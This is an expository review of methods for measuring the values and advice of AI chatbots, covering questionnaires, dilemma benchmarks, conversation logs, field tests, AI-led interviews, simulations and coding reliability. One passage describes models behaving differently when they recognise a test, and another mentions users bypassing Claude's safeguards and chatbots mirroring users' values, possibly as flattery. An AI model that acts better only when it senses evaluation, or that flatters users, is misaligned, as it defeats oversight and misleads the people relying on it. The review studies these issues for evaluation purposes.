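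A model's answers can also be consistent because it tends to agree with whatever statement it is given. Meyer and colleagues, whose work the same review describes, gave 56 models 29 psychological questionnaires that contain statements pointing in opposite directions. People who agree with "I am tidy" tend to disagree with "I am messy", so their average answers to the two kinds of statement had correlations between −0.69 and −0.82. The models' correlations ran from +0.61 to +0.81, which means that models that agreed with one kind of statement tended to agree with its opposite. If a questionnaire's statements all point the same way, such a model will appear to have a consistent trait.

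The review reports little research on the most relevant comparison, between the values a model states and how it acts. Kovač and colleagues compared the values that models expressed with what the models did in a donation task and found correlations below 0.3. With a correlation of 0.3, one measure accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation in the other. A developer who wants to know how a model allocates money should therefore test it on an allocation task rather than ask how much it values generosity.

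### Advice on real dilemmas

The daughter's chatbot mostly gives advice, so a test can ask for advice. In *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026) took 3,023 dilemmas from a Danish radio programme in which listeners describe a personal problem and a panel, usually of three guests, discusses what they should do. They sent each dilemma to the models with a question such as "What should I do?" and nothing to indicate that it was a test.

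To compare the panel's discussion with the chatbot's reply, the researchers used one language model to extract the courses of action from each text and label whether the speaker advised or discouraged them. A second model identified which actions were the same. The researchers calculated two scores from these matches and averaged them.

Suppose a panel discusses eight actions and a chatbot discusses six, with four in common. They agree on three of the four but disagree on whether the brother should come home. "Explicit agreement" is the share of common actions on which they agree, 3/4 or 0.75. "Stated agreement" divides the same three by the combined length of the two lists, which gives 3/14 or 0.21. The average of the two scores is 0.48.

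Mistral Small scored highest, with an average of 0.568. Gemma 3, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash each averaged about 0.52, and Odin Large, from a Danish company, came last of the five ranked models with 0.484. Under the published formula, a chatbot that repeated the panel's eight actions exactly would average 0.75 rather than 1, because it would get 1 for explicit agreement but only 8/16 for stated agreement.

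The formula also penalises long answers. If the chatbot in the example added four sensible ideas that the panel never mentioned, its average would fall from 0.48 to 0.46. Mistral Small tended to give shorter and vaguer advice than the larger Mistral model, which may have raised its score more than any knowledge of Danish norms. Kostiuk and colleagues did not check the final scores against people's judgements of which advice fits Danish norms. Gemma 3, one of the models being tested, also did the matching.

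Sampling remains a problem when models answer freely. Listeners wrote in with real problems, but the producers picked the entertaining ones, and guests on national radio may avoid unpopular opinions. The score measures how closely a chatbot's advice resembles what well-known people will say in public. To judge whether 0.568 is good, a developer would want to compare it with the score of a second Danish panel discussing the same dilemmas.

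### Values in a week of conversations

Anthropic studied what its own chatbot, Claude, had already told people. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, worked as follows.

1. They drew a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. Most were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
2. A language model set aside the conversations in which Claude's replies relied mainly on facts. That left 308,210. Human reviewers found this sorting 94 per cent accurate on a sample.
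3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the remaining conversations and gave short names to the values that the replies showed. It also named the values that users stated outright, and classified how far Claude had supported or resisted them.
4. To protect privacy, the system removed personal details and any label that only one or a few conversations shared.
5. A clustering program grouped the 3,307 values it had found in Claude's replies into 266 clusters, then 26, then 5.
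6. The researchers compared how often each value occurred in each kind of task with how often it would occur if the two were unrelated.

The third step involves a lot of interpretation. If a user complains that her job isn't what she expected, Claude might suggest reshaping the role, which would count as valuing "personal agency", or using it to learn something, which would count as "professional growth". Human reviewers judged that the extracted values fitted the conversations 98.8 per cent of the time. This test is easy to pass, because a reviewer who sees "professionalism" beside a polite reply has little reason to object, even if she would have chosen another word.

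The most common values were helpfulness (in 23.4 per cent of the conversations), professionalism (22.9) and transparency (17.4). Three-quarters of the values each appeared in less than 0.04 per cent of conversations (about 120). Filial piety was among the less common values. Some values were associated with particular topics, such as "healthy boundaries" with relationship advice and "historical accuracy" with controversial events. Claude supported the user's values in about 43 per cent of conversations and resisted them in about 5 per cent. It tended to state its own values more openly when it resisted.

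The study also found values that a questionnaire might not have listed. Labels such as "dominance" and "amorality" led Anthropic to conversations in which users had possibly bypassed Claude's safeguards. Most of these labels appeared in around 0.01 per cent of conversations, or about 30 in this sample. A tester drawing conversations at random would need nearly 30,000 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one such case. A benchmark with a few hundred items would almost certainly miss it, unless its author already knew what to look for.

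Logs are weaker evidence of why Claude said something, because users choose the topics. If Claude mentioned family duty more often to people with a sick mother than to people with a sick father, the reason might be that the two groups brought different problems.

It's also hard to tell Claude's values from the user's. When Claude supported a user who had expressed a value, it expressed the same value in about a fifth of cases. If a woman writes that family comes first, Claude may praise family loyalty, and if her brother writes that everyone deserves a life of their own, Claude may praise independence. Both values would be counted as Claude's, although neither reply shows what Claude would say to someone who had expressed no view. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this mirroring is a proper response to the user or a kind of flattery.

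Outsiders can't recount the values because Anthropic published the list and frequencies but not the conversations. They can try a similar method on public collections of chats, as Huang's team did for a few examples. Claude also read Claude's replies for this work, and its training may dispose it to find helpfulness too readily. And because the method needs a large number of real users, it can't show whether a new model is fit to release.

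### Field tests by an outside body

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recruits its own users for a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which tests each application in three ways. According to NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document*, "model testing" confirms what the developer claims the application can do, "red teaming" tries to make it fail, and "field testing" looks for good and bad effects in regular use. NIST says the field tests take place in "pseudo-real world conditions".

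In the earlier table, this kind of field test falls in the cell where the researcher assigns the situation and people act in their own way. For the daughter's chatbot, an evaluator could recruit 200 adults with an ailing parent and ask them to use it for two weeks. The evaluator would decide who takes part and what they use the chatbot for, but the participants would write their own messages. Assessors from outside the company could then read the conversations, which nobody could do with Anthropic's logs. The evaluator would also learn what users thought of the advice, which Huang's data don't show.

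The latest published results come from a pilot described in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. Five organisations submitted seven applications for testing in three scenarios, called TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder. Assessors annotated the dialogues and testers filled in questionnaires.

NIST combined controlled tests and open-ended description with "measurement trees". *Branching Out* (2025) introduces the method and applies it to user feedback, expert annotation and benchmark results together. Unlike a single score, a tree shows where these sources disagree. If users rate a chatbot 0.9 and experts rate it 0.3, the average is 0.6, the same as if both had given it 0.6. In the first case, users may like advice that experts consider harmful, and a developer can notice this only if she can see both ratings in the tree.

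NIST (2025) concludes from the pilot that the three kinds of testing can produce expert judgements and users' perceptions, and that these can serve as indicators of how a system behaves more broadly. The pilot shows that the approach is workable, but a further study would need to follow the same applications into ordinary use to show that a good result in a field test predicts good behaviour after release. NIST has since listed a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations, dated 18 September 2026, so other organisations may be able to run such tests themselves.

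### When a model recognises a test

Models can behave differently when they recognise a test. This affects closed benchmarks most, because numbered options are a sign of a test. For example, a model might respect the father's wishes in 95 per cent of the cases it recognises as tests and in 70 per cent of the others. If it recognises 80 per cent of the items, it will score 90 per cent. If the next version recognises all of them, the score will rise to 95 per cent, but users will still get the respectful answer 70 per cent of the time.

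Random assignment doesn't remove this problem. An experimenter can swap the son and the daughter in a test scenario and show that the swap changed the model's advice, but the model may have recognised the scenario as a test. A model that treats sons and daughters equally in a test might not treat them equally when advising a real family.

Open questions written like ordinary messages give fewer signs of being a test, which is one reason Kostiuk's team sent the dilemmas without any other instructions. But a long, neatly told dilemma may still not look much like what people type. Field tests have a similar weakness if recruited users working on an assigned task write differently from ordinary users. Logs of real conversations are the least affected, since nobody staged them, but they can't show how a model would have answered messages that nobody sent.

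A developer with her own logs can run a controlled test on real messages. With the users' permission, she can draw a random sample of messages about ailing parents and change one fact in each, such as whether the writer is a son or a daughter. The altered messages still look like ordinary use, and if the model's advice changes, she knows that the fact made a difference. This works best for first messages, because a user's later messages respond to the model's earlier answers, and the developer would have to invent new ones if those answers changed.

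## How open-ended accounts are collected, and whether they predict people better

If a chatbot's advice changes when the user is a son instead of a daughter, someone has to judge which advice is better. A developer can ask the daughter to choose between the two replies, but her choice won't reveal her reasons. A fieldworker could learn those reasons over several months, but only for a handful of families. Developers who want thousands of such accounts now use language models to interview people.

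### Turning conversations into statements of value

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman proposed moral graph elicitation in 2024. It turns chats about hard cases into linked statements of value. In later work on thick models of value, Edelman counts it among the methods that already work.

Suppose the hard case is the daughter's question about leaving her job, and a participant tells the model, "I'd want to know whether he even wants her there." Someone has to turn that remark into a statement of value. "Respect a parent's wishes" and "Don't give up your life for someone who hasn't asked you to" are both fair readings, and they lead to the same advice until the father does ask. The developer also has to decide which cases to put to people, what a link between two statements means, and when two people have made the same statement. Letting participants correct the wording would catch a bad summary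 but not a badly chosen case.

In generative elicitation, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, a language model asks a user questions about what she wants. The model might ask the daughter whether its advice should change if her brother moved home. She may have a firm view on this that she never thought to write down. But a question can steer people much as a list of answers does. If the model asks about her brother and never about money, she will talk about her brother and may not mention money.

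Both methods are older than today's language models. How well the models of 2023 and 2024 asked questions is now of historical interest, but a newer model still has to choose what to ask and how to summarise the reply.

### Interviews by machine

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built an automated voice interviewer for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They took its script from the American Voices Project, which had not written it for their tests. People tell the story of their lives and later answer questions on subjects such as arrests in the family and current social issues. A speech program reads each question aloud and a second program transcribes the answer. GPT-4o then generates a follow-up question or moves on, within time limits that the researchers set.

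In the summer of 2024, 1,052 American adults talked to this interviewer for about two hours each, and the transcripts averaged 6,491 words. Participants knew they were talking to an AI and received 60 dollars for the interview and the tests that followed. The researchers set quotas so that the sample would resemble the country, but people without a high-school degree made up only 2.3 per cent of it, against a target of 10.6 per cent. The researchers have since retitled the paper and rerun the analysis on Claude Opus 5.5, using the same interviews.

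The script determined which parts of a life the interview covered, and GPT-4o selected which remarks to follow up. If the daughter says that she "had to" move closer to her father, the next question can be about who made her, or the interview can move on to her work history. People who read the transcript later can't recover the answer to a question that wasn't asked. A fieldworker makes the same choices, but she can return to the subject the following week.

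Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, tested whether follow-up questions are worth having by interviewing American homeowners about replacement windows and doors. They randomly assigned people to either an AI interviewer that could ask follow-up questions or a fixed list of open questions on the same platform. Both groups answered aloud. Professional interviewers covered the same topics with a third group, whom the researchers recruited separately. The researchers spent roughly the same total on each group, so the human interviewers saw far fewer people.

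| | AI interviewer | Fixed open questions | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 139 | 154 | 24 |
| Average words spoken by the participant | 952 | 609 | 1,404 |
| Themes covered on the purchase (of 9) | 7.3 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| "Customer needs" found in 24 interviews | About 112 | About 76 | 109 |
| "Customer needs" found in all interviews | 238 | 188 | 109 |
| Cost per interview | $33 | $33 | $163 |

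Per interview, the AI uncovered about as many needs as the professionals did, at a fifth of the price, and clearly more than the fixed questions did. Follow-up questions seem to help in discovering what people care about.

The count of needs also depends on interpretation. A language model extracted the needs, and a program merged those with similar wording. The ten most common needs on the resulting list include "Cost-efficient window and door replacements" and "Assured of the cost-effectiveness of the window replacement", which a human reader would probably call one need. A looser merging rule would have shortened the list and might have changed the differences between the three methods.

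People also sounded more positive and more energetic when they talked to a human, according to a program that rates emotion in speech. This difference may hardly matter when the subject is windows. But Deng and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people tell an AI more when they fear being judged, and tell a human more when they want sympathy. When the daughter talks about her father, she may fear judgment and want sympathy in the same evening.

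### Predicting people from what they said

The usual way to test what a developer has learned from an interview is to have a language model imitate the person interviewed and see whether it gives the same answers as that person. After the interviews, Park and colleagues had the same people fill in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American life and opinion, and a 44-item personality questionnaire. The participants also played economic games for real money and took part in five short experiments.

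For each person, the researchers put some information about her into Claude Opus 5.5's prompt, told it to answer as she would, and compared its answers with hers. They dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview script, which left 150. When the information came from the survey itself, they withheld the question the model had to predict. In the last column of the table, a lower figure is better.

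| What the model knew about the person | Survey answers predicted correctly | Correlation with personality scores | Average error in the games (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Her other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Her interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey together | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
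| The person herself, two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

A program that gave everybody the sample's most common answer would get 59.3 per cent of the survey questions right, and knowing demographics such as age, race and party improved on that by almost nothing. Interviews and surveys each added about nine points over demographics. Using both added three more, so each contained information the other lacked. Interviews were better for predicting people's background, work, religion and well-being, while survey answers were better for predicting attitudes, presumably because those answers already expressed attitudes.

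The last row is there because people don't always give the same answer twice. When the participants took the same survey again two weeks later, they repeated their earlier answer 79.5 per cent of the time, so it would be unfair to expect a simulation to match their answers 100 per cent of the time.

One way to allow for this is to divide the simulation's score by the person's own consistency. The best simulation then scores 72.8/79.5, or 92 per cent, but a program that gives everybody the most common answer scores 75 per cent by the same division. It is more informative to measure how much of the gap between the demographic simulation and the person's own consistency is closed by adding other data. That gap is 19.1 points, of which the interview closes 47 per cent and the interview and survey together close 65 per cent.

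A simulation could also match a person's answers more often than she matches her own, without knowing her better than she knows herself. Suppose the daughter answers a yes-or-no question "yes" nine times in ten, at random. Two of her answers will match 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a program that always answered "yes" for her would be right 90 per cent of the time.

### What the interviews added

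Most of each two-hour interview added little to predictive accuracy. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 per cent of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. When they replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, which kept the facts but not the person's own wording, it fell to 68.7 per cent.

The researchers estimate that an interview directly answers about one in ten survey questions and gives grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. In their example, a participant mentions being enrolled in school. The model can infer that a full-time student probably has no job, and therefore no supervisor, so it correctly answers a survey question about supervisors.

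Deng and colleagues object that the interviews and the survey cover many of the same parts of life, such as politics and family, so some of the improvement may come from the overlap. Deleting 27 questions doesn't fully resolve this, since their subjects can still come up elsewhere. The overlap may be welcome to a developer, since she'll ask people about their parents if she wants to know how they feel about caring for parents. But she shouldn't expect an interview about one subject to predict opinions on another.

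The interviews also made the simulations less stereotyped. Simulations based only on a person's demographics agreed with that person 61 per cent of the time, and with a simulation given no information about them 75 per cent of the time. Adding the interview and survey raised agreement with the person to 73 per cent and lowered agreement with the uninformed simulation to 64 per cent. It also made the spread of simulated opinions more realistic, raising it from 70 to 87 per cent of the real spread.

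In the five experiments, however, the simulations still exaggerated the effects of the experimenters' changes. These effects were typically 8.2 times as large among the demographic simulations as among the real participants, and 4.9 times as large among the simulations that used the interview and survey. A developer who tested the widower's story on simulated people could easily conclude that the son's distance matters far more than it does.

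The games are the worst result for anyone interested in values, because they were the only test in which people gave up real money. Nothing the researchers told the model made it predict the choices better than guessing the average for everyone, which gives an error of 0.28. Measured by correlation, the richer simulations did somewhat worse than the demographic ones. These Americans' choices two weeks apart correlated at 0.90, so erratic play doesn't explain the failure. Noisy measurement could have explained why the Tsimane's generosity in games didn't match their daily sharing.

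The simulated players stuck too closely to the choices that earned the most. Park and colleagues suggest, much as critics of interviews have long argued, that interviews may show how people understand themselves and what values they express, but not how these turn into behaviour when money or reputation is at stake.

Three of the researchers founded Simile, which develops simulations of this kind, a fourth holds equity in it, and a fifth co-founded another simulation company. The study's design, data collection and first analyses came before either company existed, but the revisions came after. The new version also reports the failures at length, so these ties don't seem to have made it promotional. Replication by other researchers would still be useful.

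### Follow-up questions and prediction

Park and colleagues gave every participant an interviewer that could probe, so their study can't show whether the probing mattered. Deng and colleagues could test this because they built simulations both of the people who had answered the AI interviewer and of those who had answered fixed questions. They had each simulation predict how its person would rate two mail advertisements and two commercials on five-point scales and rank two sets of three marketing claims. None of this material had come up in the interviews.

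Simulations given only demographics missed the ratings by about 1.1 points on average. Adding the interviews reduced the error to just over 1.0 in both groups. For the rankings, simulations built on fixed questions ordered 67 per cent of the pairs of claims correctly, up from 63 per cent with demographics alone. Simulations built on AI interviews also ordered 67 per cent correctly, up from 66 per cent with demographics alone, but that rise could be due to chance.

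These small gains may not come entirely from the transcripts, because the fuller simulations also received people's answers to scales on subjects such as price-consciousness. The AI interviewer got 50% more words from people, but the measured difference in accuracy was close to zero. This doesn't prove that follow-up questions are useless for prediction, since with groups of this size the ratings are consistent with a difference of up to about a quarter of a standard deviation in either direction.

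A further test suggests why. The researchers told the simulation how the person had responded to one commercial and asked it to predict her response to the other, and they did the same with the mail advertisements. Adding this one response to a similar advertisement reduced the average error by almost 0.2 points, several times the reduction from the scales and the half-hour interview about windows.

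The researchers also gave the simulation each person's own explanation of the ranking it had to predict, but it still got only 81 per cent of the pairs right. The explanations may have been too vague to determine people's choices, even among three claims, or the model may have misread them. People also often just reacted to what they saw, while the simulations tended to give more deliberate reasons.

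The study supports a developer using AI interviews as Pew uses open questions, to find out what to ask in a fixed questionnaire. After that stage, paying for follow-up questions would make sense only if the developer expected to keep discovering new concerns.

### Simulations built from long surveys

If fixed questions predict people as well as conversation does, a developer might skip conversation and ask many fixed questions instead. Twin-2K-500, a dataset published by Toubia and colleagues in 2025, contains the answers of 2,058 people to 500 questions over three waves. Researchers hold back the answers to 88 of the questions and test whether a simulation can predict them from the rest.

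Studies disagree about how much such detail helps. Deng and colleagues report that Peng and colleagues ran 19 preregistered studies and found simulations built from extensive survey answers no more accurate than those built from demographics. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) found an advantage for survey answers, using about 175 per person from a European survey of people over 50 to predict attitudes to retirement and knowledge of finance. The simulations built from demographics gave opinions too close to the average. They also did better on financial questions than real people do, and said "don't know" less often. Using the survey answers reduced both faults but didn't remove them.

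The results may differ partly because the researchers tried to predict different outcomes. Garzón and colleagues used survey answers to predict answers on closely related subjects, as did Park's team in the survey condition of their study. Peng's studies examined behaviour in standard experimental tasks, which Park's team also found hard to predict.

Survey answers can also be interpreted before they are used in a simulation. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) had a language model rewrite the answers of 100 people from Twin-2K-500 as three-part profiles. The parts covered each person's background and beliefs, how they make decisions, and their preferences and priorities. Simulations based on the profiles were about 1.2 percentage points more accurate than those based on the original answers.

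Most of the gain came from the part on preferences and priorities. The part on how people make decisions added nothing reliable to overall accuracy. The part on preferences also drew on what people had said they would pay for things, and the improvement was mainly in questions about prices, so the result does not establish that information about someone's values makes a simulation more accurate. Price questions made up a third of the items, and when Ye and colleagues gave each of the 17 tasks equal weight, only one of the two models they tested still showed a reliable overall gain.

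They also varied how freely the rewriting model could speculate. In one version it could use only what people had stated, and in another they told it to "infer aggressively". The second version's predictions weren't reliably better than the first's.

### Why a correct prediction can miss the value

Suppose a simulation of the daughter correctly predicts that she will agree with a survey statement that children should care for an ill parent. In her interview, she explained that she is repaying her father for the years after her mother died. The prediction is scored as correct whether the simulation used this explanation or relied on her age and religion. The survey has no question about repayment, so what she said about it in the interview can't raise the score.

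This affects how we should interpret the finding in Park's study that interviews and surveys predicted equally well. The outcome being predicted was itself a closed survey, so only the kind of information that closed surveys record could improve accuracy. The same limit applies to the finding that a fifth of a transcript was nearly enough. The other four-fifths may have contained little of importance, or a great deal that no multiple-choice question could capture, and the accuracy figures would be the same either way.

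Park and colleagues also trained a set of decision trees, a standard statistical method that sorts people by a series of simple splits. The trees used demographics and survey answers, and learned from other participants' answers to the question being predicted. They got 72.6 per cent right, against 72.8 per cent for Claude with the interview and survey. Claude had the harder task, since it hadn't seen other people's answers. But decision trees don't understand what anyone values, so a score they can match isn't evidence that Claude does.

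A simulation can also score higher on accuracy by copying things that aren't values, such as a habit of agreeing with survey statements. Someone who wants to quit smoking will probably smoke tomorrow, and an accurate simulation of her would predict that. A chatbot that treated this prediction as her wish would help her keep smoking.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that a simulation could correctly predict the daughter's evening visits for a year without showing whether she goes out of love, habit, or dread of what her brother would say. Better evidence would come from situations where these motives lead to different behaviour, such as an evening when her brother is away and a neighbour has offered to sit with her father.

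Prediction still matters. A developer whose account of the daughter's values repeatedly led to wrong predictions should doubt that account. A good account should help with prediction, but a model can predict well without one.

### Asking people to judge the account

Another test is to show people what the AI has concluded and let them judge it. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) had 20 people chat for about a month with "Day", a chatbot built on Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers instructed it to behave like a curious friend and didn't mention values in the instructions. People told it about work, friends and holidays, in an average of 159 messages. They also filled in a standard 57-item questionnaire measuring 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and care for others.

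The researchers then interviewed each person with three exhibits:

1. A map of the topics that an AI had found in the chats, with the messages it relied on.
2. Four answers to each of five questions, written as if by the participant. One drew on the chats, one on the questionnaire, one on random values, and one on the opposite of the participant's apparent views. Participants rated them without knowing which was which.
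3. Two charts of the participant's values, one from the questionnaire and one from an AI that had answered the same 57 items after reading the chats. Participants chose between the charts before learning their source, and afterwards read the AI's reason for each answer.

This procedure lets people reject an account for reasons that a prediction score would miss. Some said an answer matched what they believed but not how they would say it. Others agreed with the direction of a judgement but objected to its strength.

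Written answers based on a month of conversation had little advantage over those based on a 57-item questionnaire. On personal questions, such as what love means to them, participants rated the chat-based answers 4.83 out of 6 for sounding like them and the questionnaire-based answers 4.62. Answers based on random values got 3.70, and those based on opposite views got 2.27. On a question about wealth, the questionnaire-based answers scored very slightly higher than the chat-based ones. With only 20 participants, such small differences between the two methods could easily be chance, but the questionnaire did surprisingly well given how much less information it collected.

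Fifteen of the 20 participants preferred the chart from their own questionnaire. The AI's answers to the 57 items were within one point of the participant's answers 64 per cent of the time. Two random answers on a six-point scale would be that close 44 per cent of the time.

The disagreements show how an interpreter can read too much into a chat log. One man rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6 on the questionnaire. The AI rated it 2 because he had never talked about it, but the chatbot was asking about his day and gave him no reason to bring it up. Filial duty is probably missing from the PRISM answers for the same reason. In another case, the AI took a person's cheap kebab as evidence that they didn't care about wealth.

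Some disagreements came from how people answered the questionnaire. One woman found she had misread several items, which the AI had interpreted as intended. Another thought she tended, as a Korean, to pick the middle of any scale, and that the AI's bolder answers suited her better. Neither people's own answers nor the AI's can serve as the standard for judging the other.

The man who cared about national security then read the AI's explanation that he didn't really think about the subject, and he began to agree. Several others also changed their minds after reading the AI's reasons. Yun and colleagues therefore distinguish between an account that seems right to a person and one that is right, and warn that a fluent explanation can lead people to accept views they don't hold. By the end, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, a result that reflects how convincing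 the exhibits were as well as how accurate they were.

A developer can partly separate the accuracy of the AI's scores from the persuasiveness of its explanations. She could attach equally fluent explanations to deliberately wrong scores and see how many people accept them. If people accept 80 per cent of the real scores and 70 per cent of the false ones, their approval is very weak evidence that the scores are accurate. She could also ask for a person's own view of each value before showing the AI's, and ask again a month later, when the person remembers less of the explanation's wording.

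The researchers recruited the participants, who were mostly in their twenties, through friends and colleagues. People of that age may be more likely than the widower to enjoy being described by a machine. Still, 17 of the 20 worried about companies using such methods to profile people's values.

An open account can also start from something that went wrong. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked 12 researchers to keep a diary of moments when a language model's reply didn't fit the situation. They noted what they had wanted, what was wrong with the reply and what they did about it, and later discussed in workshops which values had been at risk. They saw the failures mostly as surprises, botched tasks and socially awkward replies, and few as breaches of an ethical principle. In a diary, people write down their objection before anyone has offered them an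 interpretation of it, so a fluent explanation can't sway them. But they can record only what they notice. The daughter would write down a reply that hurt her, but she would have no way of knowing that the chatbot had given her brother different advice.

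## What makes open-ended evidence trustworthy without experimental control

Suppose the daughter keeps a diary of this kind and writes that the chatbot was cold to her on the evenings when she mentioned her brother. A developer can't tell whether mentioning him caused the coldness, because she was also tired and typing in a hurry on those evenings. The developer also can't easily compare her entry with another user's complaint that the chatbot was "preachy", since the two users weren't answering the same question. And nobody can repeat those evenings. Researchers who give up control lose some of their ability to say what caused a result, to compare one person with another, and to repeat a study exactly.

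Qualitative researchers have practices that partly make up for these losses. Many follow Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba, whose book *Naturalistic Inquiry* (1985) proposed four criteria to replace the conventional ones: credibility for internal validity, transferability for external validity, dependability for reliability (getting the same result twice), and confirmability for objectivity. In *Criteria for Assessing Naturalistic Inquiries as Reports*, Lincoln and Guba (1988) explain that they chose new terms because the old ones didn't fit the assumptions of this kind of research. The practices matter more than the terms, because renaming a standard doesn't help researchers meet it.

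### Four practices and the losses they repair

Using several independent sources helps identify causes because a pattern is then less likely to come from how one person tells the story. A fieldworker who suspects that the son sends money to keep control of his father's affairs could ask the daughter, read the messages that came with the payments, and talk to a neighbour. If each source has a one in five chance of being misleading, independently of the others, the chance that all three are misleading is less than 1 per cent (0.2³). But if the neighbour knows only what the daughter has told him, the fieldworker has only two independent sources. And even honest, independent witnesses can't show whether the daughter became the carer because she lives nearest or because she is the only woman.

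To separate those two causes, the fieldworker can search for contrary cases. If she thinks that the child who lives nearest becomes the carer, she should look for a family with a son nearby and a daughter far away. If that daughter moves home to help, living nearest can't be the whole explanation. This is the closest of the four practices to an experiment, because the fieldworker looks for cases in which the two causes would produce different results, like the hundred conflicting pairs of chatbot replies. But she hasn't assigned anyone's circumstances, so the daughter may have moved home because she had just lost her job. The search also has to be wide, because even if the fieldworker checks 30 randomly chosen families and finds no exception, exceptions could still make up nearly 10 per cent of all families.

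Returning findings to participants helps with comparison, because a researcher can compare open accounts only after putting different words into a common category. One daughter says "I owe him" and another says "he'd have done it for me", and the researcher files both under reciprocity. The two women can tell her whether the category fits. Guba and Lincoln (2001), in *Guidelines and Checklist for Constructivist (aka Fourth-Generation) Evaluation*, call such "member checks" the most important way to establish credibility. In the elaborate version they describe, people with the same stake in a programme meet in groups of 10 to 12 and agree on what they can. Representatives of the groups then negotiate over the rest, and unsettled points go on the agenda for a later round. For the daughter's chatbot, the groups might be adult children, ailing parents and paid carers.

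Guba and Lincoln seem too optimistic in thinking that errors have very little chance of surviving this process. Several participants in Yun and colleagues' study began to accept an AI's account of their values after reading its reasons, and a group can defer to its most fluent member in the same way. Researchers have recommended member checks for decades but have seldom tested whether the checks make findings more accurate.

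A record of the researcher's decisions partly makes up for being unable to repeat a study exactly. In Guba and Lincoln's version, an outside auditor goes through the researcher's notes as a financial auditor goes through accounts. The auditor looks at why the researcher made each choice of method and tries to trace each claim back to an interview or observation. A second analyst can then check whether the same notes lead her to the same conclusions, though she can't recover what the researcher never wrote down.

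None of this shows that a finding applies to other people. Guba and Lincoln leave that judgement to the reader, who compares the description with her own situation. If a report mentions that sons in the town inherit the house, a developer can see that its findings on who should provide care may not apply where children inherit equally. But she can't compare a million users with one family, so she still needs a sample of users.

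Guba and Lincoln also hold that there is no objective truth for findings to match, and that evaluations of their kind shouldn't aim to generalise. A developer can't accept this, because she needs claims about her users that could turn out to be false. But the practices don't depend on the philosophy. Lincoln and Guba note that two other methodologists, Miles and Huberman, recommended multiple sources and a search for negative cases while keeping closer to conventional standards. Fairness, a criterion that does come from Guba and Lincoln's philosophy, is also useful to a developer. It requires a report to present all the competing accounts, so a report on the widower's family that gave only the daughter's side would fail.

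### How far two coders agree

Researchers comparing many accounts usually have to code them, and they need to know whether a second person would code them the same way. For example, two coders might read 100 passages from interviews with adult children and decide whether each one expresses a sense of duty.

| | Coder B says yes | Coder B says no |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A says yes | 40 | 15 |
| Coder A says no | 15 | 30 |

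They agree on 70 passages, so their raw agreement is 0.70. But they would have agreed on many passages by luck. Each coder says yes 55 per cent of the time. If they did so at random, both would say yes to about 30 per cent of the passages (0.55²) and both would say no to about 20 per cent (0.45²), for a total of 0.505. Cohen's kappa, which Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale reported for the PRISM answers, allows for this luck:

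kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.39.

The correction matters most for rare categories. Suppose the same coders look for shame. Both find it in 2 passages, neither finds it in 90, and each alone finds it in 4 more. Their raw agreement is 0.92, but two coders who each find shame in 6 per cent of passages would agree on 89 per cent by chance. Kappa is 0.29, so this coding is less reliable than the coding of duty, despite the higher raw agreement.

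A similar gap appears in real data. For *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026), two people read descriptions of rituals and recorded whether participants moved or made sounds in time with one another. Across six features, such as synchronous singing and marching, they agreed 89 per cent of the time on average, but their mean kappa was 0.57. Kappa was 0.92 for singing but only 0.25 for synchronous movement in general, probably because ethnographers seldom state outright whether people moved together.

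A high kappa shows that two coders read passages alike, but they may agree because they share a prejudice. Two of the Delhi call takers would probably have agreed closely on which callers were "always fighting". A low kappa can mean careless coding or an unclear category, but it can also mean that a passage can be read two ways, as "I can't just put him in a home" can. So it helps to reread the passages the coders disagreed on.

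### Estimating knowledge without an answer key

Kappa doesn't show which coder is right. A debate experiment can show which judge is right because the researchers chose questions with known answers, but a fieldworker in an unfamiliar town has no known answers to check against. In 1986, the anthropologist A. Kimball Romney and colleagues published cultural consensus theory, a method that works without them. It assumes that people who know the same thing will give the same answer, while people who are guessing will agree only by luck. The informants who agree most with everyone else are therefore probably the best informed.

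For yes/no questions, assume that an informant knows the answers to a share D of the questions and tosses a coin for the rest. D is her competence. Two informants will both know the answer to a share D₁ × D₂ of the questions, and on those they always match. On every other question at least one of them is tossing a coin, so they match half the time. Their match rate, m, is therefore D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/2, which rearranges to

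2m − 1 = D₁ × D₂.

With one pair of informants, this gives only the product of their competences, but three informants form three pairs, which is enough to work out each person's competence. Suppose a fieldworker asks three residents of the widower's town, Anna, Ben and Carl, 100 yes/no questions about what people there expect of grown children. Anna and Ben match on 74 per cent of the questions, Anna and Carl on 78 per cent, and Ben and Carl on 71 per cent. The products of their competences are 0.48, 0.56 and 0.42 respectively. Multiplying the two products that involve Anna and dividing by the third gives the square of her competence, 0.64, so her competence is 0.8. Ben's is 0.48/0.8 = 0.6, and Carl's is 0.56/0.8 = 0.7.

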